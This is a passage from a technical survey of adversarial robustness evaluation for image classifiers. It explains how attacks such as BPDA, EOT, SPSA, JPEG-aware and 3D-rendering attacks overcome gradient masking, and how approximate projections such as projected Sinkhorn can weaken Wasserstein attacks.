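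Athalye and colleagues' remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real network forwards but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Some defences apply an operation $g$, such as denoising or JPEG compression, that returns nearly the same image it received. The simplest substitute is then the identity function:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

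The attacker processes the image with $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original image. This special case is called the straight-through estimator. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each step function with a ramp.

The encoding's inventors had attacked it with a method designed for discrete inputs, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 0%. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training without the encoding. The 80% was already suspect because, in the inventors' own tests, adversarial images computed on a different network had reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

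BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary gradient attack because each step is slightly wrong. It also needs a substitute that resembles the real operation. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective, because the attacker was then optimizing against a different classifier.

### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image. The gradient from one run describes only that run's choices, and a step that helps against them may not help against the next ones. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average over the random transformations $t$ instead, using the identity

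$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\nabla_x f(t(x))]$$

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by averaging the gradients from several random draws. Stochastic activation pruning sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random, and its original evaluation used only a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. They also had to fix a numerical fault in which the defence divided by numbers close to zero, making the gradient explode.

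Another defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded it with zeros at a random position. If sizes and positions are whole numbers of pixels, there are 12,528 combinations. The strongest attack in the original evaluation optimized against a small fixed set of them and left 32.8% accuracy. The defence's inventors dismissed an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible. EOT draws new combinations at every step, so it does not need to cover them all, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. Uesato and colleagues drew one new combination per step, so that gradients were averaged across steps. In their tests, accuracy was 36% under an attack on 21 fixed combinations and 1% under their attack.

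Averaging $k$ gradients multiplies the computation per step by about $k$, and halving the sampling noise takes four times as many draws. EOT also can't help if the gradient is zero or missing in every draw. Athalye and colleagues therefore combined EOT with BPDA to attack two image-reconstruction defences for ImageNet that were both random and non-differentiable. The strongest defence in that group had kept over 60% accuracy, and their attack reduced it to 0%.

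### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence may also run a long computation before it classifies an image. The chain rule then multiplies one derivative for each step. If every derivative is 0.5, thirty steps shrink the gradient by a factor of about a billion. If every derivative is 1.5, they enlarge it by a factor of about 190,000.

PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, adjusts each image to make it more probable under a generative model, then classifies the result. Its developers considered it impractical to attack the whole process and claimed 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the adjustment step, and accuracy fell to 9%.

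Reparameterization is another remedy. If the defence leaves some set of images unchanged, the attacker can restrict the search to that set, using a differentiable function $h(z)$ that produces its members. The long computation then drops out of the gradient. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a close match from an image generator. They found adversarial images among the generator's outputs. A perfect version of the defence would return these images unchanged, so its accuracy would be 0%. But the real defence finds its match by an imperfect search, which altered the adversarial images. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time, so this was the defence they broke only partially. Some of the remaining 55% accuracy may come from the same imperfect search. Later purification defences based on diffusion models also involve long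 computations.

### Search without the gradient

An attacker can also ignore the gradient and estimate the slope from the network's outputs. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which draws $n$ random vectors $v_i$ with entries of +1 or −1 and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + c\,v_i) - L(x - c\,v_i)}{2c}\; v_i$$

Here $c$ is the size of the trial change. The attack takes a step along $\hat{g}$, projects the result back onto the perturbation set and repeats. It needs no derivative, so it works on JPEG compression, which rounds numbers, and on long computations. An ImageNet classifier with JPEG compression in front of it had kept 15% accuracy on adversarial images computed for the classifier alone, but SPSA reduced this to 0%. SPSA also reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 10%. The earlier figure of 75% came from a weak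 attack computed on the undefended network, so the size of the drop means little. It is more informative that SPSA's 10% is close to BPDA's 9%, because the two attacks work differently, although the implementations of the defence also differed.

SPSA takes a lot of computation, since every random vector requires two runs of the classifier. Uesato and colleagues described gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones, and they acknowledged that a longer search might break more PixelDefend images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used SPSA to check an adversarially trained network, with a batch size of 8,192 and 40 iterations. At those settings, an image that withstands the whole attack requires at least 327,680 runs of the classifier.

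Where the gradient is informative, SPSA's extra computation does not produce a stronger attack than PGD. SPSA left that network with 64.9% accuracy, and PGD left it with 61.1%. On Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. Both comparisons suggest that PGD was working properly, but only for the kind of attack each network had trained on.

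### L∞-trained MNIST networks under L2 attacks

The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues is the clearest example of what happens when a network trained on one threat faces another, which none of the defences broken so far shows. It was trained on L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest L∞ attack in the original evaluation, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, reduced its accuracy to 89.3%.

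Mądry and colleagues also attacked the network using PGD with an L2 budget, which it had not been trained on, and reported "quite good accuracy" even at a budget of 4.5. Turning $m$ pixels from black to white moves the image an L2 distance of $\sqrt{m}$, so a budget of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 pixels. They noted that changes of this size could confuse even a person. The result therefore looked like strong evidence that L∞ training also protects against L2 attacks.

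In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested the published network with a much wider range of attacks, including two that use only the network's final label. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from an image that the network mislabels. It tries random moves along the decision boundary and towards the original image, and keeps those that leave the label wrong. Schott and colleagues' own Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the network mislabels the image, then restores pixels one at a time as long as the label stays wrong.

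An attack's median distance is the L2 budget at which it breaks half the test images. It was 4.8 for PGD but only 1.4 for the Boundary Attack, which is about the L2 distance from turning two pixels from black to white. At a budget of 1.5, accuracy was 88% under PGD, 37% under the Boundary Attack, and 35% under all the L2 attacks together. PGD therefore overestimated robustness at that budget by at least 53 percentage points.

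An ordinary network had a median distance of 1.1, both under PGD alone and under all the attacks together. L∞ training appeared to make the network more than four times as hard to break with L2 changes when measured with PGD alone, but only about 25% harder when measured with all the attacks. When the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount, the L∞-trained network was weaker than the ordinary one, with a median of 4 changed pixels compared with 9.

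### A threshold that blocks the gradient

Suppose a black background pixel with value $x$ feeds into a unit that computes $z = \max(0,\, x - 0.3)$, and the network classifies the image correctly as long as the margin $m = 0.4 - 2z$ is positive.

| Pixel value $x$ | Unit output $z$ | Margin $m$ | Slope of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −2 |

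Raising the pixel to 0.6 changes the label. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can't do this, so the network really is robust to it. An L2 budget of 1.5 is large enough to make the change, but PGD starts where the slope is zero and never moves. Restarts hardly help, because a random change of length 1.5 spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image alters each by only about 0.05, so almost every run starts on the same flat stretch.

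Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that L∞-trained MNIST networks contain units of this kind. In one of Mądry and colleagues' published networks, the three filters that matter in the first layer are approximately $0.6\max(0, x-0.3)$, $1.34\max(0, x-0.3)$ and $0.86\max(0, x-0.7)$. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 keeps most of them below 0.3 or above 0.7. No filter switches on or off in those ranges, so the loss remains smooth enough for PGD. An L2 attack can push a few black pixels past 0.3, but the gradient barely indicates which ones to choose.

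Mądry and colleagues had already noticed the thresholds and stressed that the network learned them through adversarial training alone. When they built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. The thresholds are a real part of the defence against L∞ changes, and they obstruct L2 gradients as a side effect.

Others had proposed that first-order attacks failed because adversarial training made the gradients much smaller. Tramèr and Boneh objected that this doesn't explain why the same attacks seem to work well under the L∞ bound. Thresholds explain both the failure and the apparent success. As further evidence, Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two test images, in a plane containing the changes found by PGD and by a gradient-free attack. The loss rose in sharp steps, and the gradient-free attack had succeeded in a direction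 perpendicular to the one PGD explored. Two images are a small sample, but the filter weights support the same explanation.

This also shows that masking depends on the attack as well as the network. Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients, but they tested it on CIFAR-10 with L∞ attacks. Their conclusion is compatible with severe masking on MNIST under L2.

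Even gradient-free attacks can fail here. Schott and colleagues reran their L2 version of PGD with gradients estimated from finite differences of several sizes, and still measured 88% accuracy at a budget of 1.5. SPSA would probably fail too, because it changes every pixel at once. A trial change large enough to lift black pixels past 0.3 has an L2 length of at least $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$, far outside the budget. The Boundary and Pointwise Attacks avoid this problem because they start from a misclassified image, which already contains the harmful changes. BPDA might also work if the attacker replaced each threshold with a straight line on the backward pass, since Athalye and colleagues note that it can improve gradients that exist but aren't useful.

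### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, with budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10 respectively, both separately and together. For combined training, they used either the average or the largest of the three attacks' losses. They tested each network on 1,000 images, using 100 steps and 40 restarts for PGD. The table gives accuracy under L2 attacks. Its last column counts an image as broken if PGD, another gradient-based attack or the Boundary Attack succeeded.

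| Training attacks | PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| L∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| All three, average loss | 77.7% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| All three, most harmful attack | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The L∞-trained network has higher accuracy than the L2-trained network under PGD, but its accuracy is 60 points lower under the combined attacks. A gradient attack also overstated its robustness to L1 perturbations, leaving it with 66.9% accuracy, while the Pointwise Attack left it with 15.0%. The Boundary Attack is weaker than PGD against the ordinary and L2-trained networks, whose gradients are informative, so an evaluation needs both.

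The results also show that adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking. When training includes L∞ attacks, the network learns thresholds that stop the L1 and L2 training attacks from finding adversarial images, so the training loss falls although the weaknesses remain. Researchers had thought that training on a strong first-order attack would prevent masking. The two jointly trained networks had 49.9% and 52.4% accuracy against the attacks of all three norms combined. Separate networks had reached 91.1% against L∞ attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, so a single network with no trade-off between norms could have reached 71.8% against the combination. Masking explains only part of the shortfall, because Tramèr and Boneh also found real trade-offs between norms.

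Training on L2 attacks alone did produce real robustness, which is surprising because using thresholds would have given a lower training loss. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that training had reached a worse solution to the optimization problem, but one that generalized much better to stronger attacks. To prevent gradient masking in joint training, they suggested training on gradient-free attacks or extending methods that prove robustness, though they expected both to be resource-intensive.

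The same effect did not appear on CIFAR-10. A network trained there on L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 kept 19.4% accuracy under a gradient-based L1 attack and 52.7% under the Pointwise Attack, so the gradient clearly helped the attack. Thresholds probably offer less protection on colour photographs, whose pixel values are not mostly near black or white.

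## Compression and 3D rendering: attacks with missing or misleading gradients (2017 to 2022)

An attack can lack an informative gradient even when the classifier has one, because the derivative of the attack function $A$, which computes the altered image, may be zero or misleading. This happens with JPEG compression, which rounds numbers, and with 3D rendering, where surfaces suddenly appear and disappear as an object turns.

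### Why JPEG has no useful gradient

JPEG makes image files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, describe the steps that affect the picture:

1. **Colour conversion.** A linear formula turns the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels. JPEG then halves the width and height of the colour channels.
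2. **Block transform.** JPEG cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, which give the strength of 64 wave patterns from coarse to fine.
3. **Quantization.** JPEG divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. At quality 50, the steps for brightness range from 10 to 121 and are generally larger for finer patterns. They double at quality 25 and halve at quality 75.
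4. **Decoding.** The decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size and reverses the transforms.

Only the rounding lacks a useful derivative. Suppose a coefficient is 37.4 and its step size is 10. Dividing gives 3.74, which rounds to 4, and the decoder returns 40. Any value between 35 and 45 also gives 40, so the derivative is zero, although lowering the coefficient by 2.5 would change the output to 30.

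### Replacing the rounding step

Shin and Song replaced rounding with a cubic approximation. Writing $\lfloor u \rceil$ for the nearest whole number to $u$, it is

$$\lfloor u \rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor u \rceil + (u - \lfloor u \rceil)^3$$

The approximation's slope is $3(u - \lfloor u \rceil)^2$, which is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them. The approximation differs from true rounding by at most 0.125. It still jumps at the halfway points, from 3.125 to 3.875 at $u = 3.5$, but the attack now gets a nonzero slope everywhere else except at whole numbers.

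The straight-through gradient, a special case of BPDA, keeps the exact rounding but treats its slope as 1. That slope is wrong at almost every point but right on average, since the output rises by 10 whenever the coefficient rises by 10. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses this method to alter photographs so that they resist use in deepfakes after compression. It presents the use of straight-through gradients for adversarial changes through JPEG as new, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already described the technique for such operations in 2018.

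An attacker can also avoid the problem by changing the coefficients directly. In the JPEG attack from Kang and colleagues, PGD optimizes the coefficients under an L∞ budget, and a linear decoder turns them back into an image. Their formula does not round the coefficients after the search, so the derivative of $A$ is exact. The table compares the methods on the example coefficient.

| Method | Decoded value for 37.4 | Slope the attack uses |
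|---|---|---|
| Exact rounding | 40 | 0 |
| Cubic approximation | 39.8 | 0.20 |
| Straight-through gradient | 40 | 1 |
| Coefficient search without rounding | 37.4 | 1 |

The cubic approximation gives most weight to coefficients near a rounding boundary, where a small change is most likely to have an effect. But if an image has already been compressed at the same quality, its coefficients are close to whole multiples of the steps, so the approximation's gradient is almost zero at the start of the attack. A random start would help. The straight-through gradient avoids this problem, but it gives all coefficients the same weight, regardless of how close they are to a boundary.

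Kang and colleagues ran their JPEG attack for 50 steps of length $\varepsilon/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14ε. The search can travel up to 7ε, enough to cross the allowed range of 2ε three times. They based the step size on a result for convex functions, but a network's loss isn't convex, so the search may still miss the worst point in the range.

For the ImageNet-UA version of the attack, described in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang and colleagues restored the rounding step, applied it after PGD changes the coefficients, and used Shin and Song's ideas to make it differentiable. This changes the perturbation set as well as the gradient. Suppose the attack measures coefficients in quantization steps, so that the example coefficient is 3.74. With a budget of 1, the coefficient can move between 2.74 and 4.74 and round to 3, 4 or 5. With a budget of 0.125, it always rounds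 to 4. A small budget therefore affects only coefficients near a rounding boundary, and the attack has to search a set of separate images instead of moving smoothly between them.

In *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2021) make the rounding step part of the attack. They use the gradient with respect to the coefficients to guide how each one is rounded, instead of always rounding to the nearest whole number. The example coefficient might become 3 instead of 4 if that raised the loss. The resulting file already contains whole numbers, so decoding it does not undo the attack.

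### Why a rendered image jumps

A 3D model usually describes an object as a mesh of triangles. To draw the object, a standard renderer uses rasterization, which finds the nearest triangle at each pixel's centre and gives the pixel that triangle's colour there. As the object turns, the colours within a triangle change gradually, but a pixel switches abruptly from one surface to another when a triangle's edge crosses the pixel's centre.

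Suppose a bus with brightness 0.2 stands against a sky with brightness 0.8, and the edge of the bus is two pixels from the centre of a sky pixel. Moving the edge one pixel closer leaves that pixel at 0.8, but moving it slightly more than two pixels drops the pixel to 0.2. The derivative of the pixel's brightness is zero before and after the jump, so a gradient computed this way misses changes in the object's outline, which may matter most to the classifier.

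A differentiable renderer replaces such jumps with gradual changes. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested one that uses linear interpolation, which in this example would give a slope of −0.3 per pixel. Like the straight-through gradient, this is the average slope across a jump. The approximation helps with visible edges, but hidden surfaces contribute nothing to the image, so the gradient can't indicate what will come into view as the object turns further.

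### Random search, finite differences and renderer gradients

Alcorn and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture. A pose has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation. They represented each angle by its sine and cosine, so their finite-difference search had nine parameters. It estimated the slope for each parameter $w_i$ by rendering the object twice:

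$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}, \qquad h = 0.001$$

This method needs no differentiable renderer and can detect moving outlines. A rotation of 0.001 radians shifts an edge that is 100 pixels from the axis by 0.1 pixels, so about a tenth of the pixels along that edge switch. Individual pixels change abruptly, but their sum over a long edge changes more steadily. One step takes 18 renders, whereas applying the same method to every pixel value of a 224 × 224 colour image would take 301,056 classifier runs.

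In their targeted test, Alcorn and colleagues chose 50 wrong labels per object and ran 50 trials for each, trying to make the network, Inception-v3, output that label. Every search started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 more steps. The table also gives the number of renders those steps require.

| Search | Renders after the start | Median hit rate | Median target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
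| Random search | 100 | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | at least 1,800 | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 100 | 32% | 0.22 |

The renderer's gradients did much worse than random guessing. Alcorn and colleagues improved the results by expressing each pose as a chain of 50 rotations, but still called the gradients "surprisingly noisy". They also tried six cameras at once to reach surfaces hidden from one camera, but success fell from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a tiger cat. They warn that the 32% hit rate is not directly comparable with the others because the two renderers handled lighting and surface detail differently. But finite differences still worked better than the gradients in preliminary tests that used only the differentiable renderer, which suggests that the gradients themselves were a large part of the problem.

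Finite differences beat random search at an equal number of steps, but not at an equal number of renders. Trials for the same object and target differ only in their random draws, so two independent random searches would have a median hit rate of about $1 - 0.22^2$, or 95%. They would take 800 renders including their starts, compared with at least 2,100 for one finite-difference run. The targets also favoured random search, because they were the 50 wrong labels it had found most often for each object. Finite differences did find poses with a higher target probability, so local search may still help improve a pose that random search has found.

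An attacker who will accept any wrong label hardly needs an optimizer. For the median object, Inception-v3 gave the correct label in only 3.09% of random poses. Its best result was 49.88%, for an umbrella, and even at that rate ten random poses would include at least one failure 99.9% of the time. The worst-case robust accuracy over all poses is therefore essentially zero. Alcorn and colleagues consider classifying an object in any possible pose an ill-posed task, so this perturbation set may be too large to be useful.

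Smaller changes of pose also caused errors. Starting from correctly classified poses, the researchers varied one angle at a time, trying 100 random values across a full turn. The smallest change that caused an error had a median of about 8° for pitch, 9° for roll and 10° for yaw. Neighbouring samples were 3.6° apart on average, so the true thresholds are probably somewhat lower.

They also trained an AlexNet network on harmful poses, which cut its median error on random poses of the same 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same classes, the error was still 89.2%. Even the 6.7% error is weak evidence of robustness to the worst poses, because at that rate trying ten random poses would reveal a failure about half the time, and trying 100 would almost always reveal one.

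### Lighting, materials and small changes of pose

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, had instead concluded that attacks on physical parameters are harder than attacks on pixels. They required barely visible image changes, whereas Alcorn and colleagues allowed any pose. Their differentiable renderer could change surface normals (the direction the surface faces at each point), illumination and material, but not position or rotation. The table gives success rates on 233 images after at most 120 steps.

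| Parameters attacked | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% | 99.57% |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 88.41% |
| Illumination | 29.61% | 14.16% |
| Material | 18.88% | 3.43% |
| Normals, illumination and material | 94.42% | 94.85% |

The attack on surface normals had two parameters per pixel, each affecting only a small part of the image. Illumination and material affect many pixels at once, which limits what the attacker can do and may also make the search harder. The results don't show how much each effect contributes.

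To attack position and rotation, Zeng and colleagues used Blender, a non-differentiable renderer, and estimated gradients by finite differences. They searched over 14 parameters covering lighting, colour, position and rotation. The attack succeeded on 14 of 102 images for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34, while pixel attacks succeeded on 99 and 102. The attack on AlexNet had 500 steps and the one on ResNet-34 had 200, so estimating gradients took at most 14,000 and 5,600 renders. ResNet-34 may look more robust partly because the attack on it was shorter.

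Low success rates like these would look like strong robustness if someone reported them as a held-out score. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that a more powerful optimizer might find more adversarial examples. Alcorn and colleagues' results cannot show how many more it would find, because their poses could change the image by any amount. Like stAdv, the Blender attack penalized visible changes instead of setting a hard limit, so it has no fixed worst case.

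Zeng and colleagues also tried to recreate successful pixel attacks on AlexNet by adjusting the physical parameters. They tested two optimizers at three learning rates, and the wrong label survived in only 8 cases. They concluded that either no matching parameters exist or the available optimizers could not find them. They still suggested a defence based on this failure, in which a system would estimate the 3D scene behind an image, render it again and classify the result. If the optimizers were at fault, a better search might defeat this defence.

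### Searching over distributions of viewpoints

Dong and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, search for a distribution of harmful viewpoints instead of a single one. They first encode a real object as a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a network that learns from photographs of an object and can then render it from new directions. If $R(v)$ is the image from viewpoint $v$, a search of this kind looks for the distribution $p$ that maximizes

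$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the distribution could shrink to a single point.

Averaging over viewpoints gives the search a slope even where the loss jumps. Suppose a classifier fails whenever the camera angle exceeds 20°. At 10°, the derivative of its error is zero. If the attacker instead draws angles from a normal distribution with mean 10° and standard deviation 10°, 15.9% of them cause an error. Moving the mean to 11° raises this to 18.4%, so the attacker learns which way to go. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope is

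$$\nabla_{\mu}\, \mathbb{E}[L(v)] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(v)\,\frac{v - \mu}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

The right-hand side depends only on the losses of sampled views, so this kind of search works with any renderer. A wide distribution can detect distant failures but blurs narrow ones. Each step also requires enough samples to overcome the noise.

The average loss over a distribution is also lower than the loss at its worst viewpoint unless all the viewpoints are equally harmful, and the entropy term favours a wider distribution. To estimate worst-case accuracy, an evaluator should therefore count an object as misclassified if any sampled view fools the classifier. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticizes *ViewFool* for not finding diverse adversarial viewpoints, despite the entropy term. A distribution with a single peak would have this weakness if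 the harmful viewpoints formed several separate regions, as harmful angles often do for rotated photographs.

Recent work on related attacks also finds that the best optimizer depends on the problem. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) simulates scratches on a camera lens that mislead networks estimating distance. It compares L-BFGS with three gradient-free optimizers, including CMA-ES, which repeatedly moves and reshapes a normal distribution towards its best samples. With 100 evaluations per video sequence, CMA-ES had about the same effect as the other two gradient-free methods had with 360 and 440. L-BFGS was weaker even with 450. Doubling the CMA-ES budget to 200 changed the effect by 2.7 percentage points on average, so 100 evaluations had not found the worst case.

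*AdvSplat* (2026) alters the pixels of photographs to attack networks that build 3D scenes from them, and reports that gradient-based search generally beats gradient-free search if the gradient estimate is good enough. *ALLUDE* (2026) runs PGD, Auto-PGD and a version of AutoAttack through a differentiable renderer to change only an object's surface texture, within an L∞ budget. This moves no edges, so it avoids the jumps that make pose attacks difficult.

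### Optimizing on an approximation and scoring on the real system

An attack on an approximate codec or renderer $\hat{A}$ may fail on the real one, $A$. If the researcher scores the attack on $A$, the measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, though possibly a loose one. If the researcher scores it on $\hat{A}$, the measured accuracy could fall below the worst-case accuracy, because the images may lie outside the real perturbation set. In the JPEG example, the cubic approximation decodes the coefficient as 39.8, which a real decoder with a step of 10 never produces.

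The possible loss from a mismatch has a simple limit. Suppose the classifier's loss on the two versions differs by at most γ for every allowed δ. If $\hat{\delta}$ is the worst point for the approximation and $\delta^*$ is the worst point for the real system, then, writing $L_A$ and $L_{\hat{A}}$ for the two losses,

$$L_A(\hat{\delta}) \;\ge\; L_{\hat{A}}(\hat{\delta}) - \gamma \;\ge\; L_{\hat{A}}(\delta^*) - \gamma \;\ge\; L_A(\delta^*) - 2\gamma$$

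The attack therefore loses at most 2γ. In practice, nobody knows γ over the whole perturbation set, and measuring it at random points may be misleading because a search for high loss tends to select points where the approximation exaggerates the loss.

Shin and Song attacked a defence that compresses each image with JPEG before classifying it, so their attack changed pixels under an L∞ budget. To test whether smoothing JPEG's rounding step weakened the attack, they optimized on their smooth approximation and measured accuracy with the JPEG codec in TensorFlow, a machine learning library. With a budget of 3/255 and JPEG quality 50, ten steps reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the smooth rounding weakened the attack by at most 0.6 percentage points in that setting.

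Choosing the wrong quality level did far more damage. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a smaller budget of 1/255, again after ten steps.

| Attack optimized against | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Classifier without JPEG | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| Quality 25 only | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
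| All four settings | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

The attack designed for quality 25 worked well at that level, but at quality 75 it did less harm than an attack that ignored JPEG. To fix this, Shin and Song combined the gradients from all four settings, giving more weight to those where the loss was lower. The combined attack worked much more evenly across the settings, but it needed four gradients per step, and at quality 25 it left the model's accuracy 15 points higher than the attack designed for that level did.

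*Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) objects that real attackers don't know the JPEG quality level. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) models how social networks choose the quality, then builds a differentiable codec to match. In a robustness test, the evaluator chooses the codec and knows its settings, so there is little excuse for designing the attack around different ones.

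Zeng and colleagues introduced a different mismatch by clipping any pixel that changed by more than 18 on the 0 to 255 scale. The final image therefore might not correspond to any set of physical parameters. For ResNet-34, clipping affected at most 6.3 pixels on average in a 448 × 448 image, so it probably made little difference.

For 3D attacks, the real system may be a camera rather than a better renderer. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 mislabels and rendered their own 3D models in the same poses. The network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders based on photographs of unusual poses, but it correctly labelled about 45% of those based on photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures. A search over renders would miss photographs that the network mislabels when it labels the matching renders correctly, so it can overestimate robustness to real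 photographs even if it tries every pose.

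## Wasserstein, L1 and perceptual distances: attacks with constraints that are hard to enforce (2019 to 2023)

Some attacks have an informative gradient, but projecting the image back onto the perturbation set after each step is difficult. This projection takes one line of arithmetic under an L∞ or L2 budget, but under other distances, finding the nearest allowed image is itself an optimization problem, which PGD has to solve at every step. Researchers have often used an approximation instead. If the approximation pulls the image back too far, the attack uses only part of its budget and may stall because each projection undoes the previous step. If it doesn't pull the image back far enough, the attack violates its own constraint.

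### Moving pixel mass

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed limiting attacks by Wasserstein distance. This distance treats an image as mass spread over a grid, with more mass in brighter pixels. It is the lowest cost of rearranging the mass of one image to form the other, where moving mass costs the amount moved times the distance. For images $x$ and $z$ with equal total mass,

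$$W(x,z) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j$$

Here $\Pi_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The table $\Pi$ is called a transport plan. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a small change by this measure, although it can change many pixel values completely. If the total mass is 1, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel.

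A full transport plan for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has over a million entries, so exact projection with a standard solver would be far too slow. Wong and colleagues let mass move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, which leaves 25 destinations per pixel. They also replaced the exact projection of an image $w$ with an easier problem:

$$\min_{z,\,\Pi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w - z \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} \log \Pi_{ij}$$

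The constraints on $\Pi$ stay the same, and its total cost must not exceed ε. The added entropy term allows a fast algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a matrix. But the term also favours plans that spread mass. Swapping equal amounts of mass between two neighbouring pixels adds to the total cost without changing the image, so a plan can have a cost of ε even though another plan would produce the same image at a much lower cost. The perturbed image still lies within the Wasserstein budget, but the attack can't reach all of the perturbation set.

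At a budget of 0.1, this attack lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a network with certified protection against small L∞ changes fell only from 66% to 61%, and Wong and colleagues concluded that its robustness seemed to transfer well to Wasserstein attacks. A network adversarially trained on the Wasserstein attack kept an accuracy of 76%.

### Exact projection and Frank-Wolfe

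In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) measured how much budget the approximation wastes. They generated two random vectors of 400 entries, separated by a Wasserstein distance of 0.797, and projected one onto the ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection ends at a distance of 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn ended between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the weight of the entropy term. Reducing the weight further caused numerical errors. With a radius of 1, the vector was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

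A rough calculation shows why this can stall an attack. Suppose that each projection cuts the distance from the original image by 30%, as in the best of those last results, and that each gradient step adds at most η. The distance after $k+1$ steps is then at most

$$d_{k+1} = 0.7\,(d_k + \eta)$$

which never exceeds 7η/3 if the search starts at the original image. With steps of 0.01, the search stays within 0.023 of the original, however large the budget and however many steps it takes. Wu and colleagues did find that the attack barely reduced accuracy when its steps were small.

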